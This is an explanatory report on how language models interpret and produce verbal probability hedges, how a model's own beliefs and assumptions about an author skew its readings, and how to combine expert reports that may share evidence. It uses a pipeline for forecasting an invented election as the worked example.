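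Five points is small next to the disagreement between human readers. The sums matter more because they show that rewording a claim can change its probability. If people put "likely" and "unlikely" at 85 in total, they give an on-time election a probability 15 points higher when they read "postponement is unlikely" than when they read "an on-time election is likely". For models the difference is only 4 points. A pipeline that rewrites every claim as one about an on-time election can lose a difference that the author may have intended, so it should convert the original wording to a number first and then subtract from 100 if the claim was about postponement.

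Asking for an explanation along with the number made most models' answers more consistent from one attempt to the next, but the models moved further apart from one another and the upward shift remained. Some smaller models got worse. In at least one attempt, GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and gave "impossible" 90%. When gpt-oss-20b had to explain "almost certain", it sometimes estimated how likely anybody was to type the prompt, and answered 1%. Several larger models that had given steady answers for "possible" began to vary, perhaps because the explanations brought up both of the ways people interpret the word.

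Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converted between numbers and phrases consistently. They gave it a random number, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, so a model with an average error near 25 is useless.

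Some error is unavoidable if a model uses only a few values. With k evenly spaced values, each one covers a stretch of the scale 100/k points wide. The average distance from the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its width, so the smallest possible average error is 25/k points. The table compares this minimum with the actual error for six of the 19 models.

| Model | Distinct values used | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
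|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Mistral-7B did no better than chance. The large models did well, but a model's answers can be perfectly consistent with each other and still differ from what people mean by the words. The study used only one wording of the instructions, and its benchmark is more than thirty years old, so some of the upward shift could come from the prompt or from changes in how people use the words.

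Tang and colleagues tested 17 expressions in short sentences, in English and a second language. The results are now mostly of historical interest because the main models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE-4. In English, GPT-3.5's estimates differed significantly from those of 123 surveyed people on 11 expressions, and GPT-4's differed on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from the human median, though it matched people on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Changing the subject of the sentence from "he" to "she" made no significant difference to either GPT model.

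Changing the language sometimes changed the probability a model assigned to a phrase. For "we doubt", GPT-4's median estimates in Chinese and English differed by 40 points, and GPT-3.5's differed by 65. The usual Chinese verb can mean either "doubt" or "suspect", which may explain the gap. Newer models may no longer have this problem, but a pipeline that processes translated reports should still keep the phrase in the original language.

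### From numbers back to words

Agencies may also want a model to do the reverse and put a calculated probability into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, presented as if they came from a forecasting program. They asked the models to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The lists differed in where the values centred and how tightly they clustered. The events ranged from floods and cancer to restaurant recommendations.

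The main score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases a model never uses. (Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call this score calibration, but it doesn't involve outcomes.) GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and chose the same phrase every time it was given the same list. On average, its choices were also within about 8 percentage points of the midpoints of published ranges, including the IPCC's. Six of the other models, most of them small, scored below 0.70.

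For certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether or not the values were tightly bunched. Telling them explicitly how concentrated the values were didn't help. The choice of measure accounts for part of the low score. When the researchers scored GPT-5.4 against the variance of the predictions, it rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. An agency could reasonably let a strong model turn 70% into "likely", but an analyst should provide the statement of analytic confidence.

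### When a model wrote the hedge

All of this assumes that a person chose the word "likely". If an analyst drafted Report A with a chatbot, the chatbot may have chosen it, and then neither an official scale nor a table of how people interpret such words is a reliable guide to its meaning.

Duan and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer science exam questions using hedges from a list. They then found the number for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right. The number for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 in the table of human readings, and for "almost certain" it was 0.677, compared with 0.92. "I think" was 0.71, so it was a better sign of a correct answer from GPT-4o than "very likely" was.

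These exact values shouldn't be taken too seriously. Three very different phrases share the value 0.355, and "likely" comes out at exactly 0, which can't be a sensible estimate of how often such answers are right. The fitting method also pulls the values of similarly spelled phrases together, probably including those of "likely" and "unlikely". And a model told to hedge may add the phrases for style. The general problem doesn't depend on this one experiment, though.

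Even if a model doesn't use hedges as people do, its hedges could be converted into probabilities if it used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how often the new answers didn't contradict it. Then they averaged that confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge. For GPT-5, this average was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set but by 0.26 on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges had such similar averages that they barely distinguished one level of confidence from another. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) also found that models didn't rank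 their hedges consistently across datasets.

Training can make a model's hedges match its confidence more closely. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) tested three small models on a score where 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the model's confidence and 1 means they match it perfectly. The untrained models scored 0.52 to 0.59, even when the prompt asked for hedges. After training on answers whose hedges matched how often the model gave the same answer, they scored up to 0.79. But a ministry usually won't know which model drafted a report or how its developer trained it.

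If the analyst settled on 70% and the chatbot only chose a word for it, the GPT-5.4 results above suggest that the word is probably fine. If the chatbot also made the judgement, "likely" may carry almost no information about what any expert thinks. The extraction record should therefore have a field for AI drafting, and the best remedy is to ask the analyst for the number.

### Phrases that resist a number

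"Cannot rule out" literally means only that the chance is above zero. In the table from Duan and colleagues, "can't rule out entirely" averages 0.365, from just 27 ratings. "Non-negligible chance", whose literal meaning is only slightly stronger, averages 0.60, also from 27 ratings. Neither figure is a safe estimate of what a consultant means by "cannot rule out" a coup, because people often use the phrase for events they consider remote but too serious to leave out. It is better to record a wide range, or no number at all, and rely mainly on the base rate for the forecast.

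Another problem with "some risk" is that "risk" can refer to how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is. "Some risk of violence" and "some risk of long queues" could describe very different chances. The table has no entry for the phrase, and the closest entries range from 0.29 for "small chance" to 0.485 for "there is a chance". If the rest of the report doesn't make the intended probability clear, the pipeline should flag the phrase for a person to review.

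Double hedges are easier to handle. Duan and colleagues average the numbers for all the hedges in a statement, citing research that listeners do roughly the same. By that rule, "it may be likely" becomes (0.495 + 0.655) / 2, or about 0.58. But some compound phrases have their own entries in the table, and these don't always fit the rule. "I'm not sure, but it may be" is listed at 0.53, though "not sure" and "may" are both below 0.5. "I have no doubt, I mean I'm sure it's" is listed at 0.81, lower than "no doubt" or "sure" alone, perhaps because people who insist too much sound less convincing. An entry for the exact compound is better than an average. Hedges on different claims, as in "postponement is unlikely, but some disruption is possible", should never be averaged.

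Averaging goes badly wrong when one of the phrases is about analytic confidence. In the table, "uncertain" has a value of 0.356 and "not sure" 0.42, so people seem to interpret a lack of knowledge as a chance below one half. Suppose a report says an on-time election is "likely, although we are uncertain". The averaging rule gives (0.655 + 0.356) / 2, or 0.51, so an author who meant 70% with weak evidence appears to be giving roughly even odds. The result also depends on which outcome the sentence names. "It is uncertain whether the election will be on time" would give an on-time election a 36% chance, while "it is uncertain whether the election will be postponed" would give it 64%, although both sentences mean the same thing.

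Recording analytic confidence in a separate field keeps the model from mixing it up with likelihood, provided that the conversion step uses only the likelihood phrase. A simple test is to run the conversion twice, with and without the sentence about confidence. If the number changes, the model is mixing up the two.

### Readings for the three reports

For the invented election, suppose the funding deadline in Report B has passed without the money arriving, so the report's condition is met. Suppose also that nobody expects the government to cancel the vote outright, and that Reports A and C don't name a scale, so the American band serves as a working range for both. Every number in the table is the chance that the election is held on time, and the last column is invented.

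| Report | Hedge | Range from a scale | Average human reading | Model's reading in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "likely" to be on time | 0.55–0.80 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| B | "a realistic possibility" of postponement | just over 0.50 to 0.60 | no entry | 0.60 |
| C | "probably" on time | 0.55–0.80 | 0.68 (for "probable") | 0.72 |

The reading for Report A is a little above the human average and well inside the range. For Report B, the model put postponement at 40%, the bottom of the British band, because one member of the team thinks it unlikely. The middle of the band, 45%, would give 0.55 for an on-time election. That is arguably the better reading of the main judgement, since the dissenting view is recorded separately. Anyone who uses the number should be able to see which point in the band was chosen.

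Report C comes out 2 points higher than Report A, its only source, just because its author wrote "probably" instead of "likely".

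## How a model's own beliefs change its reading of an expert

The model that read Report A as 0.70 was given the claim about the election as well as the word "likely", so its own view of the election may have influenced the number. This prior import is hard to spot in a single reading, because 0.60 is also inside the American band for "likely" and would have looked just as reasonable. Detecting it requires an experiment that keeps the word the same and changes the claim.

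### The 2024 experiment

Belem and colleagues first measured how people interpret expressions of uncertainty when they have no opinion about the claim. They gave 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", which no reader could check, and asked for the probability from Maria's perspective. They used 60 such claims and 14 expressions, and each person rated every expression twice.

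Ten language models then answered the same questions. Each model's score was the chance that its answer matched a randomly chosen person's. People disagree so much that always giving the most popular answer would score only 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, and seven of the ten models scored significantly higher.

The next test used 60 claims from easy trivia questions, half true and half false. "Likely" should mean the same whether Maria is talking about the right capital of Peru or the wrong one. But the models' scores fell by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 for people. GPT-4 still scored 22.1%, compared with 16.7% for individual people, so a model can interpret hedges better than a typical person and still have a bias that people mostly lack.

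The six models with the highest scores showed this bias, reading the expressions an average of 7.0 points lower when the claim was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. If all 14 expressions count equally, "possible" accounts for half of the average gap, and the other 13 average less than 4 points each. Perhaps a model's belief about the claim determines which of the two common readings of "possible" it uses.

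Averaging over all the claims can hide this effect. GPT-4's average reading of each phrase was slightly closer to the human average on the trivia claims (3.8 points away) than on the uncheckable ones (4.6 points), probably because readings that were too high for true claims offset readings that were too low for false ones.

Belem and colleagues repeated the test on 400 claims from school science questions. Every model except the small Gemma 2B again gave higher readings for true claims, with gaps of 5.9 to 17.3 points. The bias also persisted when they sampled the models' answers at random instead of taking the most probable one, with gaps on the trivia claims of about 11 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4 and 28 points for ChatGPT. The two headlines from June 2024 fit the same pattern. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly, it agreed with the climate claim, where it had strengthened "probable",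 and disagreed with the vaccine claim, where it had weakened the word.

### What is known about newer models

All ten models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Petridis and colleagues tested many newer models but deliberately set this question aside to study the words on their own. A model could assign 70% to the bare word "likely" every time and still assign it 60% next to a claim the model rates as false. Their test can't detect that difference, so a good result on it isn't evidence that a model avoids prior import.

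Related experiments give mixed evidence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* found no correlation between models' beliefs and their rewrites. This is mildly reassuring, but rewriting a sentence is a different task from assigning it a probability.

Models did worse on a simpler task. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open-weight models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked, "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. On average, the models' accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false than when it was true. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember that X". The models did 14 points better on false claims than on true ones when the statement was "I seriously doubt that X".

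The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 43% of sampled answers, the model mainly checked whether X was true, although the question didn't ask for that. Those answers were right 25% of the time on false claims, compared with 76% for the rest. The models ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may do better. The questions were also about the user's own beliefs. *Belief in the Machine* (the 2024 version of the benchmark) is closer to the ministry's task in one respect, because it includes questions about what other people, named Mary and James, believe.

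Expert reports may be especially prone to this problem because they hedge claims and present them as somebody's belief. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, told 18 open models false facts in 19 ways and checked whether the models accepted them. Attributing the claim to somebody's belief ("My brother believes ...") or hedging it with "might" was among the least persuasive ways, and larger models generally relied more on their own knowledge. The test asked about the facts, so the models were right to keep to what they knew. The same habit would be an error if it carried over to questions about what an analyst meant.

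### A formula for prior import

A simple model of prior import uses the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the reading = b × log-odds of the reported probability + c × log-odds of the model's own belief.

The number b measures how strongly the reading follows what the author meant, and c measures prior import. A perfect reader has b = 1 and c = 0. Suppose instead that b = 0.8 and c = 0.2, which are invented values. Report A's author means 0.70, and the model believes the chance of an on-time election is only 0.20. Then the log-odds of the reading are

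0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (−1.39) = 0.40,

which is a probability of 0.60. If the model's own belief is 0.90, the reading is 0.75. The table gives more cases, including one for Report B if its author means 0.55.

| Model's own belief | Reading of a report that means 0.70 | Reading of a report that means 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
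| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

With a belief of 0.20, the model would give the ministry a reading in which Report B's author considers postponement more likely than not, the opposite of what the author meant. The two reports also look more alike than they are, because b = 0.8 shrinks the distance between them by a fifth in log-odds. At a belief of 0.50, the readings are still too low, entirely because b is below 1, which pulls every reading towards 50%. There is no prior import in this case, since the log-odds of 0.50 are zero.

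The results from Belem and colleagues give a rough idea of how large c might be. If the models gave the true claims a 95% chance and the false ones 5%, and the readings centred on 50%, then a gap of 7 points corresponds to c of about 0.05, a gap of 17 points to 0.12, and the 49.5 points for "possible" to 0.37. If b is 1 and the model's belief about the election is 0.20, these values would lower a reading of 70% by about 1.5, 4 and 12 points. So for a fairly clear word such as "likely", prior import might matter less than the ordinary disagreement between human readers, but for a vague phrase it could be the largest error in the reading. These figures come from old models and from facts the models already knew. No experiment has measured c for events that haven't happened yet.

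The formula is also too simple, because it gives every phrase the same c. But *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) fitted a similar line to models' answers in problems with a known base rate. Jhang first moved all answers into the range from 0.5% to 99.5%, because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite. Anyone fitting b and c would have to do the same.

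The target for c may not be exactly zero either, because an event's base rate also affects how people read the words, as in a 1986 experiment cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. So it is worth comparing a model with people on the same claims, as Belem and colleagues did, before treating the whole effect as an error.

### Beliefs about the person reporting

A model can also have beliefs about a report's author. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) gave identical reports to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and changed only the description of the person reporting.

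The task was a game with two urns, one with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. The model had to work out which urn the chips were coming from. It saw one chip itself, and then another participant reported the colour of a second chip. These reports were true 80% of the time, but the model didn't know that. It had to state how reliable it considered the participant, as a probability q, before updating its belief. If a share p of the chips in the red urn are red, and the same share of those in the blue urn are blue, a report of "red" should raise the log-odds of the red urn by

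log [((1 − p) + q(2p − 1)) / (p − q(2p − 1))].

For example, with p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the report raises a 50% probability to 62%. With q = 0.5, the formula gives zero, so the report has no effect.

The models often chose exactly 0.5 and hardly ever a value between 0.5 and 0.6, so Arnold and colleagues treat 0.5 as a refusal to assess the person rather than strong distrust. GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort had the widest gap by race. It answered 0.5 for 46% of the reports when the prompt described the participant as Black and 9% when it described them as white. When it did assess the participant, it trusted Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81. Over all sessions, average trust was 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants, so an audit that left out the refusals would have found a small bias in the opposite direction.

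The pattern was very different in other models. Claude Opus 5 never set a report aside, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so somewhat more often for white participants. Irrelevant details, such as the participant being left-handed, also tended to raise the refusal rate. This makes it hard to predict which details about an author will affect a given model's response.

The reports in this game were colours, so the experiment doesn't show that a description of the author changes how a model interprets "likely". How trustworthy the author is should affect the forecast but not the reading, which should be the same for a good analyst and a bad one. But a prompt that asks for a single number can mix the reading with the forecast, and then the description can affect both.

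A model's beliefs about the subject can also affect how much weight it gives an expert's reputation. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) invented two village forecasters. One had been right about the river level in 18 of 20 weeks, the other in 10. Each then endorsed explanations of events in the village. In five of six models, the better forecaster's endorsement was worth 18 to 30 points more than the other's when the explanation was a hidden natural cause, such as conditions in the goat pens causing a fever. When the explanation was a spirit, the better forecaster's endorsement was worth at most 6 points more.

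The models initially gave the spirit explanations a chance of only 0–7%, which might explain why those figures moved little. But for four of the five models, the difference remained when Guan had them answer as villagers who believe in spirits, which raised the starting figures well above that range. The models seem to have treated a record with rivers as irrelevant to spirits, which is fairly sensible. The risk for a ministry is that a model might also ignore a consultant's good record when the consultant warns of something the model rates as very unlikely.

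### Asking what the author believes

The easiest remedy is to ask the model about the author's belief instead of the event. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 passages that contradicted facts it had memorised. When asked a plain question, it returned the memorised answer 35.2% of the time. When they presented the passage as something "Bob said" and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", the rate fell to 11.0%. Adding an instruction and worked examples with false facts lowered it to 3.0%.

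This helps, but it can't be the whole solution. The questions in the experiment by Belem and colleagues already asked for the speaker's belief, and the models still gave lower readings for false claims.

A more explicit instruction may work better. When Nguyen and Salim told their models not to fact-check the claim, average accuracy on false claims across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" rose from 48% to 81%. When they told the models to fact-check it, accuracy was 37%. The ministry could use this instruction: "Give the probability that the author of this passage means to convey. Do not assess whether the author is right." The prompt in *Know Or Not* (2025), a software library for testing models, also includes a rule against adding opinions "beyond what's explicitly stated in the context". Nobody has tested whether such an instruction also reduces the bias in numerical readings.

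Wording that works for asking a model what a report's author believes can be wrong for asking it to make a forecast. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gave models a new piece of information about an everyday scene, introduced either as "something else you learned" or with "Someone said that". The "Someone said that" wording moved the models' probabilities 2 to 9 points less in 13 of 15 set-ups. Giving hearsay somewhat less weight is reasonable, but "someone" is a much weaker source than a government analyst. If the forecasting step uses the phrase "the author believes", the model may give the report too little weight. That step should therefore identify the author and include the evidence the report cites.

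### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Another obvious instruction is "ignore anything you know about this country". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar one in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, on nine models and 477 forecasting questions. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions had resolved before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. The others had resolved afterwards. If the models had managed to ignore what they learned about later events, they would have done about equally well on both sets.

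The models did much better on the questions whose answers they had probably seen. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% for business questions but just 33% for politics and geopolitics, the category that would include the election. Models trained to reason at length before answering had larger gaps than the others, although almost 99% of their written reasoning contained no forbidden knowledge. An official could therefore check the reasoning, find no mention of past postponements, and still have a biased reading.

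Questions from the last three months of 2024 came before the end of DeepSeek-V3.2's training data and after the end of GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on them, with a Brier score of 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204, although the two models did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. Harder questions therefore seem unlikely to be the only reason that models do worse after their training data ends. A vague belief about a future election may, however, be easier for a model to set aside than knowledge of an outcome.

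In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They could therefore compare each answer with what the model would have said without that information. The table shows how far, on average, GPT-4.1's answers were from those it gave without it.

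| What the model received | Average distance in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 3.85 |
| Instruction to ignore them | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 |
| Full text, then a redacted copy in the same conversation | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the truly blind ones. Sending the redacted text to a fresh copy of the model worked, because that copy had never seen the original and couldn't use the missing details. Arnold and colleagues also had trouble with instructions. When they told GPT-5.6 Luna to treat the participant's description as irrelevant, it set aside 63–93% of the reports in every group, including those from participants with no description.

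Nguyen and Salim's "do not fact-check" instruction probably worked where these other instructions failed because it specified which question to answer, while the others required the models to work out what they would conclude with less information. People are bad at that too, as research on hindsight bias shows. A pipeline should therefore state the question precisely and leave out any information the model shouldn't use.

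### Masking names

One way to leave information out would be to replace the country, the government and the event with neutral labels before a fresh copy of the model reads the hedge. A masked version of Report B would read "there is a realistic possibility that Government X will postpone Vote Y". Similarly, *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) used passages about imaginary things as a neutral comparison, because a model can't have memorised facts about them.

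Masking can fail because the text may still reveal the country. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), which trained a model on anonymised text, reports that its anonymisation software missed 10–13% of the names, and that descriptions can identify something even when its name is removed. A phrase such as "the government that postponed its last two elections" could identify a country in this way. Masks can also confuse a model. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), a model was asked which country had the most Nobel laureates in science on a continent whose name was masked, and it answered with a made-up placeholder.

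Masking also removes useful context. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini estimate from company earnings calls whether Standard & Poor's would downgrade the company's credit rating. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Estimates from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than those from anonymised ones. About 59% of the loss arose because the model read the same passages differently without the names and numbers. An announcement of 10,000 layoffs, for instance, is bad news at a failing shop chain but may be good news at a profitable technology company. The rest of the loss arose because the model picked out different evidence.

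That argument against masking is strong for a forecast but much weaker for a reading, because much of the lost context is knowledge that the reading is supposed to exclude. The ministry can mask selectively. It should remove the country, the event and personal details about the author. It should keep the exact hedge, the author's agency and the date of the report, because they show which official scale applies. This is easy with the extraction records, since each of these items already has its own field.

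Masking everything except the hedge would completely prevent the model's own beliefs from affecting its reading, but it would also reduce the pipeline to a table that assigns each hedge a fixed probability. A reasonable compromise is to run both masked and unmasked versions and have a person review any report where the results differ by more than a few percentage points.

### Letting the model's knowledge in openly

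The model's own knowledge can still be useful. For example, it may include two earlier postponements that none of the three reports mentions. The ministry can ask the model for its own forecast in a separate conversation that includes none of the reports, and record the answer under its own label. The official then sees "Report A: 0.70" and "model's own forecast: 0.20" instead of a single 0.60 for Report A. They can ask what the 0.20 is based on, and leave it out if they already knew about the postponements.

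The separate forecast also makes it possible, in principle, to correct a contaminated reading. Rearranging the formula gives

log-odds of the reported probability = (log-odds of the reading − c × log-odds of the model's own belief) / b.

With b = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the correction turns a reading of 0.60 and a belief of 0.20 back into the original 0.70. This works only if b and c are right. If the true values are b = 1 and c = 0.05, the model reads 0.70 as 0.685, and the correction changes that to 0.79, which is much further from the original than the uncorrected reading. Unless the ministry has measured b and c on its own system, it is better off keeping the model's belief from affecting the reading than trying to correct for it afterward.

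The value of a model's own forecast depends on the model and what it can look up. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no news or search. On questions from after their training data ended, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Always answering with the base rate would have scored about 0.216, so the models' knowledge helped a little. The newest Claude model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a stronger model with access to current news should do better.

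The more radical option is to skip the readings and ask a good model for a forecast based on the reports and everything else it knows. This might well produce the most accurate number, which could be enough for an official who only wants to know whether to fund a contingency plan. But an official who has to tell a minister what the experts think can't use that number, because the experts may have had almost no influence on it. Keeping the readings separate takes only a few more calls to the model, and the same model can still use them to make the final forecast.

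A separate forecast may not be independent evidence, though. The model may have learned about the country from the same news stories that the analysts read, or from earlier reports by the same agencies. In that case, the ministry would count some of the evidence twice if it gave the model's 0.20 full weight as a fourth opinion.

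## Combining several reports that may share evidence

The model converted the three invented reports into probabilities of 0.70 (Report A), 0.60 (Report B) and 0.72 (Report C) for an on-time election. The ministry needs a single number, but common formulas for combining these probabilities give results from 0.36 to 0.90 because they are based on different assumptions about the experts' sources, which are often missing from the reports.

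### Four formulas

The simplest formula is the average of the probabilities:

(0.70 + 0.60 + 0.72) / 3 = 0.67.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each of the common formulas for combining probabilities gives the correct answer. Averaging is correct when the numbers describe alternative cases and only one case applies. Suppose Report A's author followed either the American scale or the IPCC's, and both are equally plausible. The middle of the band for "likely" is about 0.68 on the American scale and 0.83 on the IPCC's, so the average, about 0.75, is a sensible reading. Three experts' opinions about one election aren't alternatives, since all three experts could be well informed. But averaging still cancels out some of their random errors. Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, cite evidence that simple averages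 often do as well as more complicated methods.

Averaging the log-odds instead gives log-odds of 0.73, which is a probability of 0.68. That is close to the plain average, but the two methods differ more when one expert is nearly certain. For reports of 50% and 99%, the plain average is about 75% and the log-odds average is 91%. Averaging log-odds is correct when all the reports restate the same evidence. It is also correct when the base rate is 50% and two experts with separate evidence both give log-odds twice as large as they should be.

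Forecasters sometimes extremize the average, which means pushing it towards 0 or 1 by multiplying the average log-odds by a number γ greater than 1. With γ = 1.5, the average log-odds rise from 0.73 to 1.10 and the probability rises to 0.75. Forecasters do this because, if each expert knows something the others don't, their combined evidence justifies more certainty than any one of them expressed. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. The right γ depends on the experts. For two experts who have separate evidence and overstate their log-odds by a factor of k, the right γ is 2/k. A value that suits cautious forecasters would therefore probably be too high for the overconfident NATO officials in Friedman's study.

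Bayesian combination is the method used earlier for two experts who both said 70%. It adds each expert's evidence to the base rate:

combined log-odds = base rate + (A − base rate) + (B − base rate) + (C − base rate),

with every term in log-odds. This is correct if the experts' probabilities are calibrated, they all started from the same base rate, and their evidence is independent given the outcome. With a base rate of 50%, whose log-odds are zero, the three readings simply add up to 2.20, which is a probability of 0.90.

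The three reports don't meet the independence condition, because Report C cites only Report A. Dropping Report C leaves log-odds of 1.25, a probability of 0.78. Counting Report A's evidence twice had lowered the estimated chance of postponement from 22% to 10%.

Now suppose that 80% of comparable elections take place on time, and that the authors of Reports A and B both started from that figure. Its log-odds are 1.39, so both authors must have found evidence against an on-time election, worth −0.54 and −0.98. The combined log-odds are

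1.39 − 0.54 − 0.98 = −0.13,

which is a probability of 0.47. Leaving Report C in would lower this to 0.36. So double counting doesn't always make an event look more likely. It exaggerates whatever evidence it repeats.

| Formula | Reports A, B and C | Reports A and B only |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Average of log-odds, times 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
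| Bayesian, base rate 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Bayesian, base rate 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The ministry pays for its contingency plan if the chance of an on-time election is below 65%, and the estimate is clearly below that only with a base rate of 0.80. Reading Report B as 0.55 instead of 0.60 would change the Bayesian results for Reports A and B by only 4 or 5 percentage points. Asking the authors what base rate they started from could therefore help more than working out exactly what "a realistic possibility" means.

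### When two "likely" verdicts become "very likely"

People combine verbal forecasts differently from numerical ones. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, ran eight studies with 7,334 people. When two advisers both gave 60%, people typically averaged the forecasts and answered 60%. When both advisers called an event "likely", people were more inclined to count the forecasts and conclude that it was "very likely". Similarly, *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) found that two forecasts of "rather unlikely" moved people's estimates down towards "quite unlikely".

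Even when verbal forecasts agree, however, most people don't become more confident than the forecasters. Chicago Booth, Gaertig's business school, describes a study in which two financial advisers both said a stock was "rather likely" to rise, equivalent to 7 on a ten-point scale. Just over 29% of participants who saw those words answered 8 or higher, compared with a little over 10% of those who saw numbers.

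Counting is right when the advisers have separate evidence and the base rate is about even. The two independent forecasts of 70% in the earlier example combined to 84%, which is "very likely" on the American scale. Averaging is right when both advisers used the same evidence. The choice between the two methods shouldn't depend on whether the advisers gave their forecasts in words or numbers.

Strueder and Windschitl tested both factors in two studies, each with about 240 people. Participants estimated a tennis pair's chance of winning after hearing from two scouts. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different one. In the first study the scouts always agreed, and participants answered on a nine-point scale. The second forecast moved their estimates towards certainty by an average of 0.38 points when the scouts had separate evidence and 0.22 when they had the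 same evidence. Forecasts in words moved estimates by 0.45 points and forecasts in numbers by 0.15. So people took shared evidence into account when the experimenters made it obvious, but whether the forecasts were in words or numbers made more difference.

For the election, an official who counts verdicts would combine "likely" in Report A and "probably" in Report C into "very likely", even though both come from one expert's judgement. Replacing the words with probabilities should reduce this risk, but it could also lead the official to average Reports A and B when the two together justify more certainty than either author has.

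### Copied and independent agreement can look the same

Report C's author at least admits to relying on Report A. When authors don't name their sources, nobody can reliably recover the connection from the reports alone. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proved this with a simple case. An event has an even chance of happening, and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both predict it. If one report is a copy of the other, the probability is still 0.70. If the reports are independent, it is

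0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845.

A formula or model given only the two reports gets the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer. That answer is off by at least 0.07 in at least one case. A more capable model can't fix this, because the reports don't contain the information needed to tell the cases apart.

Real reports contain clues about whether they share evidence, such as the same mistake or unusual detail. But one author can rephrase another's report beyond recognition, and two independent authors can use the same stock phrases. In one of Bara's experiments, software estimated the number of separate sources by grouping reports with similar text. Its estimate changed by 1.4 on average when Bara varied how the reports presented their content, but by only 0.04 when the true number of sources changed fourfold.

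Bara also measured the effect of ignoring shared evidence. A small language model read invented memos about a company's quarterly revenue and estimated the total. Bara then combined up to 32 estimates from the same memo as if they were independent, and calculated a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32. Ranges from a formula that accounted for the shared memo contained it between 85% and 94% of the time. When 16 estimates came from 16 different memos, the figure was 93% for both formulas, so the problem came from sharing a memo rather than from the number of estimates.

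The ministry would make the same mistake if it asked a model to read Report A ten times and treated the answers as ten opinions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* makes a similar point about several AI agents that share a model or a document collection. (*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even if nothing in the conversation confirms where it came from.)

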